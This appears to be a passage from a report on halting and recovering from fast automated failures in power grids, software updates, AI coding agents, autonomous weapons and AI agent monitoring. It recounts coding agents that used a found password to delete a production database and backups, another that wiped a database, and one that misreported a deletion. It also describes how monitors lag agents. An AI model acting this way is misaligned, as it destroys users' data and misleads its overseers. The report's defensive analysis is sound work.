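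Operators cannot shut down a whole power grid while they work out what is wrong, because that would cause the blackout they are trying to prevent. Disconnecting part of the grid can save the rest, as it did at the French border, but only if engineers know beforehand where to cut. Red Eléctrica argues that it could not have confined the failure to one part of Spain, because the grid is closely interconnected and nobody could have known which plants would disconnect next.

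Markets and grids also have to coordinate at different times. Exchanges can agree on one index and halt trading together when it crosses a threshold. The owners of hundreds of power plants and data centres cannot consult one another during a 21-second cascade, so they have to agree beforehand on how much disturbance their equipment should tolerate. Because each owner would prefer settings that protect its own equipment, a grid operator or regulator has to set the limits and check that the relays follow them.

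## Undoing the damage and restarting

Recovery involves three tasks that can take very different lengths of time: repairing the harm, restoring the service and deciding whether the system may run again. Suppose a warehouse robot pulls down a shelf. Staff may restore the service within an hour by fetching orders by hand, but replacements for the broken goods may take a week to arrive, and it may be a month before someone has inspected the robot and allowed it back to work.

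### How fast recovery has to be

Organisations that depend on computers usually set two targets for recovery. The glossary entry *RTO* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines one of them, the recovery time objective, as the time a system's components can spend in recovery before the organisation's work suffers. A shop that can take orders on paper for four hours might set a recovery time objective of four hours for its ordering system.

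The recovery point objective is the amount of recent data the owner is willing to lose, measured in time. In most organisations it equals the interval between backups, according to TechTarget's *Business impact analysis for business continuity*. A company that backs up its database every midnight and loses it at 6 p.m. loses 18 hours of data. That is acceptable if the objective is 24 hours, but not if it is one hour.

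Mean time to repair is the measured average time from a failure until the service is back, not a target. It depends on when the clock starts. If nobody notices a failure for an hour and a technician then fixes it in ten minutes, the repair took 70 minutes from the failure but 10 from the start of the work.

An organisation can meet its recovery time objective while much of the harm is still unrepaired. Ohio State University stops counting recovery time once the system works and its users can use it again. Those users still have to check the data and enter whatever they wrote on paper during the outage.

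### Faster repair or fewer failures

Availability is the share of time for which a system works. If the system runs for an average time *M* between failures and each repair takes an average time *R*, then

availability = *M* / (*M* + *R*).

A system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is available 99.0% of the time. Cutting the repair to 5 hours raises this to 99.5%, and so does doubling the running time to 2,000 hours. Halving the repair time always raises availability by the same amount as doubling the running time, because availability depends only on the ratio of running time between failures (*M*) to repair time (*R*). Faster repair is often cheaper, since it may require only keeping a spare part in stock, whereas halving the number of failures may require a new design.

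But the formula includes only lost time. Suppose an hour of downtime costs $1,000 and each failure also destroys $90,000 of goods. A ten-hour outage then costs $100,000. Halving the repair time reduces the cost per 1,000 hours of running to $95,000, while halving the number of failures reduces it to $50,000. Halving the repair time is worth as much as halving the number of failures only when harm is proportional to downtime.

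### Which actions can be undone

How much recovery can achieve depends on what the system did.

| Kind of action | Example | What recovery can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Moving files to a recycle bin | Puts everything back as it was |
| Compensable | Buying the wrong shares | A second action, selling them, offsets most of the first |
| Irreversible | Publishing a secret or killing a person | Restores the service but leaves the harm |

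Fast recovery can replace a fast stop for reversible actions if it removes all the harm before the harm matters to anyone. It can only partly replace a fast stop for compensable actions, because some loss remains each time. Knight Capital used further trades to get rid of about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions but still lost about 7% of that amount, and a quicker stop would have left it less to offset. Recovery cannot replace a fast stop for irreversible actions.

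Sorting actions this way is harder than the table suggests, because the same action can belong to different kinds at different times. In April 2026, customers of Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, had 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a storage volume if they deleted it through the website. A program that sent the same instruction directly to Railway's systems deleted the volume at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April asked for any copy of it. An employee replied that such deletions were permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the website.

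An action can also be reversible within a system but have irreversible effects outside it. Restoring a deleted booking system brings back the bookings, but it doesn't help customers who turned up during the outage and found no record of their reservation.

Even where everything can be restored, a late stop lengthens the repair. If an agent deletes *r* files a second for *t* seconds, and the owner can restore *s* files a second, the last file is back

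*t* × (1 + *r*/*s*)

seconds after the first deletion. An agent that deletes 480 files a second for 100 seconds, with restoration at 120 a second, causes an outage of 500 seconds. Each extra second before the stop adds five seconds to the outage. Copying back a whole disk avoids this, since it takes the same time however many files are missing, but it also overwrites any good work done since the copy was made.

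### CrowdStrike: a quick stop and a slow repair

The damage from a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released on 19 July 2024 was mostly reversible, but recovery took far longer than stopping the update. CrowdStrike's program looks for signs of attack on its customers' computers. The update, sent to Windows computers at 04:09 UTC, contained 21 values where the program expected 20. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the mismatch made the program read memory outside its proper area, which crashed Windows. A tool meant to check updates missed the error because of a bug.

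CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were under 1% of all Windows machines but included many at hospitals and airlines.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it. Those that had often kept restarting, loading the faulty file and crashing again. A computer could recover without manual repair only if it downloaded the corrected file before the next crash. CrowdStrike advised customers to plug machines into a wired network because it connects sooner after a restart than Wi-Fi does. If that failed, somebody had to repair the computer by hand, for example by starting it from a USB drive. Computers with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key.

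Repair by hand is slow because each person can work on only a few machines at a time, and the update had reached millions at once. If half of the computers each needed 15 minutes of a technician's time (an invented figure), the work would take more than a million hours, or over 100 hours each for ten thousand technicians. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. One of these could repair a computer stuck in a reboot loop without anyone touching it, if the computer had a strong network connection.

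CrowdStrike reported that by the evening of 29 July, the number of its Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update. That was nearly 11 days after the release, or about 200 times as long as the stop had taken. The percentage covers all installations, including those that never crashed, so it does not show how quickly the crashed ones recovered. The number online also normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

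Stopping the update sooner would have spared some computers, but probably fewer than the time saved would suggest, since many had presumably received it in the first few minutes. Releasing the update in stages would have limited the number that needed repair. A computer that crashes repeatedly could also restore its last working settings automatically, so that recovery no longer depends on a technician or a network connection.

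### Two databases that coding agents deleted

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its database in nine seconds on Friday 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how an AI agent found a password in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway. The volume held the live database and its backups, so both disappeared.

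PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. Crane loaded it, which partly restored the service and let the rental companies work again, but most of the harm remained because every booking from those three months was missing. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

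More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway restored the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that this took less than 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in contact. The repair therefore took less than 2% of the outage, and nearly all the rest was spent finding out that a repair was possible.

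Recovery was possible because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer asks for them. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced. The delay doesn't prevent an outage, but it gives people two days instead of seconds to notice and respond before the data are lost for good.

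Two months earlier, at about 11 p.m. on 26 February, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran a command that removed the servers and database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. The command also removed every backup that the engineer Alexey Grigorev could see. The database held two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and Fortune (2026) also reported it.

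Grigorev paid for faster support from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the hosting company, which found a copy of the data that did not appear in his account. AWS restored the data, including one table with 1.9 million rows, about 24 hours after the deletion. Until then, Grigorev had to consider that it might be permanently lost.

In both cases a single command deleted the database and its backups, and the surviving copy was one the customer could neither see nor delete. Neither customer could have counted on that copy. Backups therefore need to be inaccessible with any password the agent might use or find.

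Backups also need testing. Grigorev had assumed that the daily backups would still be there, and had not tried a full restoration. An automatic process now builds a new database from the latest backup every night and checks that it can read the data. The build takes 20 to 30 minutes, so the test also measures part of the recovery time. A designer should treat an action as irreversible until a test of recovering from it has succeeded.

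### Agents that repair their own mistakes

A person needed hours to organise the repair in both of these cases. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested whether AI agents could detect and repair their own mistakes. It uses rules written in ordinary language, and each rule names the tool that triggers it, the condition to check and the repair to make. In one example, pouring triggers a check for whether the liquid has landed on an electrical appliance. If it has, the repair is to switch the appliance off and clean up the spill.

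After each step, the agent checks the rules that apply to the tool it just used. If it finds an incident, it carries out the repair and abandons the task. It then writes a new rule that blocks any future plan that would cause the same kind of incident.

The researchers tested AIR on a coding agent, an agent doing chores in a simulated home and a web-browsing agent, all running OpenAI's GPT-5. The tasks came from collections designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's incident counts.

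| Agent | Detection | Repair | Writing a new rule | Incidents detected | Detected incidents repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7 s | 11 s | 49 s | 96% | 100%, where repair was possible |
| Household | 9 s | 22 s | 94 s | 100% | 94% |
| Browser | 12 s | 26 s | 36 s | 94% | 98% |

Detection and repair together took between 17 and 38 seconds on average, far less than a person would need to understand most of these incidents. But the detection time starts only after the harmful step has finished, so an agent like the one at PocketOS would have deleted the volume before the check began.

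The qualification in the table's first row applies to most of the coding agent's incidents, because only 122 of the 567 were of types that the study counted as repairable. For the other 78%, AIR could only try to prevent a repetition. These included incidents in which the agent deleted sensitive files or posted them online. Some were flaws in code the agent had written, which a programmer could presumably correct later, so the share that was irreversible is smaller than 78%.

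Keeping the new rules from each round prevented most incidents when the same tasks came up again. Xiao and colleagues ran 100 coding tasks three times, and incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. For 100 household tasks, they fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2. Because the tasks did not change between rounds, these results do not show how well the rules would work against a new kind of mistake.

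When the researchers removed the repair instructions and left each agent to work out its own repair, the success rate fell by 11 percentage points for the household agent and 21 for the browser agent, and repairs took about a third longer. Somebody therefore has to plan the repair before the incident. The researchers had descriptions of the dangers to plan from, which an operator facing an unfamiliar failure would not have. GPT-5 could also write the rules, but it sometimes prescribed impossible repairs, such as restoring a file that no longer existed anywhere.

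AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, although the browser agent finished only 8 of its 35. A system with a 6% false alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 50 tasks. The checks made safe tasks take 40 to 44% longer.

AIR is also less independent than the automatic stops on aircraft or in chemical plants, because the model that made the mistake also judges whether it was a mistake and repairs it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR's reliability depends on the agent's reasoning and suggest passing doubtful cases to a person. In Abdelwahab's experience at Railway, an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going, and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it.

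### What to know before a restart

A system may work again before it is ready for normal use. *Contingency Planning for Information Systems* (Radack, 2010) summarises US government guidance that separates recovery, which gets a system operating, from "reconstitution", in which staff test it before returning it to normal.

Operators must remove the cause of a failure before restarting the system, or the failure will happen again. After CrowdStrike's update, machines kept failing because every restart loaded the same faulty file. Automatic restarts should therefore have a limit, such as three attempts in ten minutes, after which a person has to intervene. Operators must also remove the cause from every copy of the system. Knight's technicians changed their router before they understood the fault, and spread it to seven more servers.

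Knowing the cause of a fault may not make it safe to restart a system if the repair has changed what the system will do next. Grigorev had stopped his agent once before it deleted the database. The agent was creating duplicates of existing equipment because the file listing that equipment was on his old computer. He understood this, stopped the agent and then let it resume to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old file to the new computer. The agent loaded it, and a command to remove everything on the list now applied to the real site. Once the file had arrived, checking what the command would delete before the agent ran it could have prevented the loss.

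The system that failed is a poor source of information about the damage. Fortune (2025) quotes a user who regretted believing an agent from the coding company Replit when it wrongly reported that it had deleted a database. Someone should inspect the data directly and look for scheduled tasks and unsent instructions that would run as soon as the system starts.

The protections must also be working again. If a company has used its only good backup, a second deletion may be permanent. Grid operators face a similar problem when a newly restarted area collapses and they must begin again from a neighbouring one.

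Waiting until a restart is known to be safe also has a cost. Suppose an outage costs $10,000 an hour, a repeat of the failure would cost $500,000, and an immediate restart has a 20% chance of causing a repeat. The expected cost of restarting now is $100,000. If five hours of investigation would reduce the chance to 2%, waiting would cost $50,000 for the outage and $10,000 for the remaining risk, so waiting is better. If the outage cost $50,000 an hour, waiting would cost $260,000, and restarting now would be better. For a hospital's systems, the outage may be more dangerous than a repeat of the failure.

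An owner who doesn't yet know the cause can usually restart the system with limits tight enough that a repeat would do little harm, such as access to a test copy only, and relax them as evidence accumulates. AIR in effect restarts an agent on the next task with one more rule. The second round of the coding test still produced 6 incidents in 100 tasks, with most of the new rules in place. That rate may be acceptable for mistakes the owner can undo, but not for deleting the only copy of a database. Grigorev went back to using his agent, but it may now only propose changes to the site. He reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.

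## Autonomous weapons and military targeting

Recovery cannot reverse a death caused by a weapon that fires at the wrong target, so protection has to come from limits on the weapon and the ability to stop it. But some weapons exist to defend against attacks that can arrive faster than people can respond, and stopping one of these needlessly can also cause deaths.

### A ship's last few seconds

Many warships carry the Phalanx, an American gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. An anti-ship missile may fly five metres above the waves, where a radar 20 metres up first detects it at about 28 kilometres. The missile then reaches the ship in about 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or in 40 seconds at 700 metres per second. Forty seconds is long enough for an alert crew to approve the launch of a longer-range interceptor.

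The Phalanx is for missiles that get past the interceptors. It is effective to about 1.5 kilometres, and it has to destroy the missile some distance away (say 500 metres), or the wreckage may still hit the ship. That leaves 3.3 seconds against the slower missile and 1.4 seconds against the faster one, which is about as long as a surprised driver takes to start braking (1.5 seconds).

The crew's main decision therefore comes earlier, when they choose whether to let the gun fire automatically. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx in standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The opposite mistake happened in a 1996 exercise, when a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. Both crew members ejected.

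### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a land-based American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Britain's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming towards them. The Tornado did not answer their system's electronic request for identification, probably because its transponder had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

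The crew could have used that minute better with more information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, although waiting would have been the wrong choice if the target had really been a missile.

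On 2 April a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers in standby so that they could not fire without a further human step. When a missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to fire them without a human decision to shoot.

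In its 2005 review of the Patriot's performance, the US Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. When friendly flights outnumber missiles by so much, even a rare error matters. If the computer mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alarms would be false.

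The board found that the identification equipment had performed poorly and that Patriot units shared too little information. It also criticised the largely automatic operation, in which crews learned to trust the software, as better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the crews, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that supervising automation takes more expertise than people expect and that the Army had been slow to develop it.

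### The damage before a person regains control

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre proposed judging an autonomous weapon by the damage it could do before a person regains control, which is separate from the chance that it fails. A weapon that rarely fails can still carry a large risk if one failure would be disastrous.

The number of attacks is the rate of attack multiplied by the delay before a person regains control, capped by the ammunition. A Phalanx fires up to 75 rounds a second and holds about 1,550. The other figures in the table are invented.

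| Weapon | Rate | Ammunition | Delay | Most it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | 75 rounds a second | 1,550 rounds | 5 seconds | 375 rounds |
| Phalanx | 75 rounds a second | 1,550 rounds | 30 seconds | 1,550 rounds |
| Missile battery | 6 targets a minute | 8 targets | 30 seconds | 3 targets |
| One attack drone | 1 target | 1 target | 1 hour | 1 target |
| 200 attack drones | 1 target each | 200 targets | 1 hour | 200 targets |

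The Phalanx empties its magazine in 21 seconds, so a supervisor who needs 30 seconds to stop it is too late to prevent any of the firing. A faster supervisor does make a difference with the missile battery. Only the number launched matters for the drones, since each can attack once and an hour is long enough for all of them to do so. The 200 drones might also all make the same mistake at the same moment because they run the same software, which separate human crews would be unlikely to do.

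The count doesn't measure how much harm each attack does. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with two missiles, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Two missiles would be a small number in the table. Weapons therefore need limits on what they may aim at, and where, as well as limits on ammunition. Limiting a defensive weapon's ammunition also reduces the number of missiles a ship can stop.

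### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input, and to less autonomous ones. All must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023) notes that this phrase is unchanged from the directive's previous version.

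The directive also requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for tanks for 20 minutes. If it has found none by then, it must end the search unless an operator gives it further input, which is impossible if it has lost radio contact.

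The directive sets no maximum period or area and leaves both limits to the commander. A commander who intended a 20-day search could satisfy the same clause. But someone must have a period and an area in mind, and the weapon must be able to keep to them.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and other crewed platforms from attacks that leave little time to respond or arrive in large numbers, provided they target objects, not people. Weapons such as the Phalanx fit this description. Ordinary testing and approval rules still apply to them. The exemption makes military sense, but it removes the extra review from weapons whose supervisors have the least time to intervene.

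Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised a further loophole that lets specified officials waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". It also cited a Pentagon spokesperson's reported 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed the review. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. This made the deadline 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). No replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force, though the lack of an announcement is weak evidence. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would manage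 the risks of a rapid update. He was concerned about changes that would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

The House's draft defence bill would also require the Pentagon to update the directive, but the Senate's is more specific about what the rules should contain. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says it is uncertain whether the Senate provisions will pass the full Congress. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command's mission includes quickly building large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons, which would mean more machines could share a fault.

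### A legal duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty to cancel or suspend an attack binding on all states under customary law, and US military doctrine also requires feasible precautions.

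The duty is useful only while someone can still learn of the mistake and act on it. A cruise missile flying 700 kilometres at 880 kilometres an hour is in the air for about 48 minutes, and later versions of the American Tomahawk can accept a new target in flight. An unguided shell lands within a minute or two, and nobody can recall it.

Lawyers disagree about whether a drone that searches for six hours and may strike five vehicles is carrying out one attack or several. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander must weigh everything foreseeable before launch, and most of the protection for civilians comes from tight limits on time and area. If each strike is a separate attack, the case is stronger for requiring that a person be able to judge each one as circumstances change, or that the drone be able to detect when it should not fire. Treating each strike separately protects civilians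 better in a place where a school bus might arrive in the fourth hour, but it may rule out such drones wherever the enemy can jam radio.

### Mines that must expire

Lawmakers have set time limits for simpler weapons that attack without a person's approval. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines forbade drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control. Because the hour starts when control ends, the rule limits what Scharre would measure more than a century later.

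The 1996 version of Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs flat, must disable enough of the rest that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10% fail to destroy themselves, the backup has to disable 99% of those.

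Anti-personnel mines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a mine with a time limit still endangers civilians until it deactivates. This is one reason the 1997 Ottawa Convention bans these mines entirely for its member states. An autonomous drone could be more selective, but it can also travel to places its commander did not expect, so it needs limits on both area and time.

### Lost contact and stops the enemy can trigger

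Armies jam each other's radio links, so some weapons are designed to work without one. Russia's V2U attack drone reportedly selects and strikes targets without radio control, according to Tan. Once such a drone is in the air, its operators may have no way to stop it or regain control before its flight ends.

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when its communications link fails. If it stops, an enemy can disable a whole attack with a jammer. If it continues, jamming can keep a commander from calling off the attack when new information requires it. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact, but it did not forbid them from attacking a target that an operator had already selected.

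The right default depends on how much harm a needless stop would do. If an attack drone turns back, its owner can usually attempt the mission again, but a ship may be lost if its gun stops when the data link fails. It is reasonable for the drone to hold fire and the gun to keep working, provided the gun shoots only at fast objects coming towards the ship.

An onboard timer needs no signal that an enemy could jam. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and must stop after 30 minutes can still travel 50 kilometres, so it also needs a geographic boundary. The boundary relies on navigation, and a false satellite signal could make the drone miscalculate its position. A second means of navigation, such as matching the ground below with stored images, makes this attack harder.

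An enemy might also forge the stop command. Single-use codes prevent an enemy from recording a real command and replaying it, but no code can prevent an enemy from deliberately triggering a legitimate stop, for instance by painting a red cross on a lorry full of ammunition. That would break the laws of war, but a drone that ignored red crosses would attack real ambulances. Commanders have to accept that an enemy will sometimes exploit a stop that protects civilians.

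### Could machines start a flash war?

Scharre and others have warned of a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's flash crash. They argue that opposing autonomous systems would react to each other faster than commanders could understand or stop them, and that the two sides would have no shared way to pause. A small incident could then grow into a war that neither side had chosen.

The first premise holds only if each side's machines are allowed to respond to the other's. A Phalanx gun that shoots down a missile doesn't attack the ship that launched it, so two fleets with only such guns could not set off a chain of retaliation. But a state that fears losing its drones on the ground might let them strike first at whatever seems to threaten them. Neither side could test the interaction beforehand because each would keep its software secret. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*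 (2020), a RAND study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a wargame. One game can show that such escalation is possible under its rules, but it can't show how likely it is.

Distance limits how fast most weapons can react to one another. If two fleets are 100 kilometres apart and their missiles fly at 300 metres per second, each volley takes five and a half minutes to arrive. Ten alternating volleys would take nearly an hour, giving commanders some chance to intervene. Gunboats three kilometres apart could exchange fire every few seconds, and programs attacking computer networks could react within milliseconds, so the second premise is most convincing at close range and in cyberspace. But even an hour may be too short for two governments to establish what happened, and both could have lost ships by then.

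Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and a 1972 agreement set rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. No authority can halt two opposing armies the way an exchange can halt trading for buyers and sellers at once, and a side that pauses its weapons alone may lose them.

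New international limits on autonomous weapons look unlikely for now. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a 2025 expert report that recommended a permanent international dialogue and a ban on AI programs authorising nuclear strikes, but compares advocacy for such measures to "screaming into the void". Each country can still limit its own systems without a treaty, by refusing to let machines retaliate or by requiring a person to authorise any attack after the first few.

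Even if all three premises hold, the argument must also show that a fast exchange of fire would lead to war. Leaders can decide to stop. When Turkey shot down a Russian bomber in 2015, the two countries quarrelled for months but did not go to war. Stopping might be harder after machines had sunk several ships and killed hundreds of people. The argument gives good reason not to let machines retaliate on their own, but it doesn't establish that any defensive weapon acting within seconds is likely to start a war.

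### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 raises a different problem, because people approved the strikes and the speed came from software that helped choose them. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (Brennan, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Brennan, a US Air Force officer, describes Palantir's Maven Smart System as the centre of the targeting effort, with Anthropic's Claude as an additional reasoning layer. According to Air Force Times, Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

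A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because many people can work at the same time and planners can prepare targets long before a war. If each review took one person four hours, 1,000 reviews would take 4,000 hours of work. 167 people working around the clock could finish them in a day, and 500 people on eight-hour shifts could sustain that pace. But the average is just as consistent with reviewers only glancing at each target. Only records of who checked what, when and against which evidence could show how thoroughly the targets were reviewed.

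Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told Newsweek that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and that mistakes will follow. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thought that whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. He also warned that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up errors based on false assumptions.

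Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review when people select every target, however fast the recommendations come. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. CSIS argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the recommendations under weapons rules, but it wouldn't give a reviewer more time or better information.

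### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek reported that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children, while *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame, but The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake.

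The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which were a lawful target, according to Just Security. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error on the target list. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained the alerts (relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). In a letter that month, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the list for years after American intelligence warned that it should be removed, and why an analyst's concerns had gone unheeded.

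Other accounts give AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed the strike on overreliance on Maven, old intelligence, and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Current and former members of the civilian-harm staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran.

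These explanations can all be partly true. The error was years old, so the speed of the recommendations cannot have created it, but it may have entered a fast process in which nobody took the time to check it. Pressure to strike so many targets at once may have discouraged a second look. If CNN's sources are right, people passed over a warning, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed the pop-up. The main unknowns are whether Maven recommended the school and how long anyone spent reviewing it. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

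Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A mistake alone does not prove such a failure, because commanders are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Evidence of ignored warnings would make the case much stronger by showing that someone knew the information needed checking.

There was time before the war to recheck the targets. If each check took two hours, 50 analysts could have rechecked 1,000 targets in a working week. Entries on a target list could also have expiry dates, so that one with old evidence drops out unless someone renews it, much as some mines deactivate when their batteries run out. An officer in a hurry could not dismiss the expiry with a click. Some real military targets would also drop out whenever analysts fell behind, and commanders would have to accept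 this or hire more analysts.

American personnel reportedly knew within hours that they had hit a school. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that two stages of damage assessment were complete within a week, but leaders had held off for months on ordering the third, an intelligence review that would help explain what had happened. US forces struck an average of about 2,400 targets a week during the campaign, so any other entries with the same fault would have needed checking within days to make a difference.

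## AI agents on computer networks

The time budget applies to AI agents as it does to ships' guns and trading programs, which do one kind of thing very quickly. But it is harder to know in advance which of an agent's actions could do harm, because an agent can write code, send messages, change settings and start other agents.

Carlucci and colleagues turn this into three requirements for companies that use coding agents internally:

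1. Detection and intervention must be faster than any of the agent's actions that matter for safety.
2. If they are slower, the system must notice the gap and either slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up.
3. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the agent, audit everything it did while oversight was too slow, repair the harm and redesign the system to prevent such gaps, all before the agent resumes.

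The first requirement is more useful if it compares the response time with the time to harm, instead of comparing a delay with a speed, as its literal wording does. An agent that edits a document every two seconds may do no harm until someone publishes the document the next day, so a monitor that takes half an hour to respond is fast enough. For a single destructive command, like the one at PocketOS, the check has to happen before the command runs.

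### A thirty-minute delay

The paper reconstructs companies' monitoring arrangements from their documents. In these arrangements, an AI monitor reads the record of an agent's work, filters discard most of the cases it flags, and people review a few of the rest. The documents that give a timing for human review put it about 30 minutes after the interaction ends.

An agent that acts every two seconds and goes straight on to its next task takes 900 more actions in the 30 minutes between the end of a task and its review. Long tasks lengthen the delay. If an agent makes a harmful change ten minutes into an eight-hour task, the review comes 8 hours and 20 minutes after the change, and the agent has taken about 14,000 more actions by the end of the task. The monitor's warning may also arrive after a colleague has accepted the agent's code.

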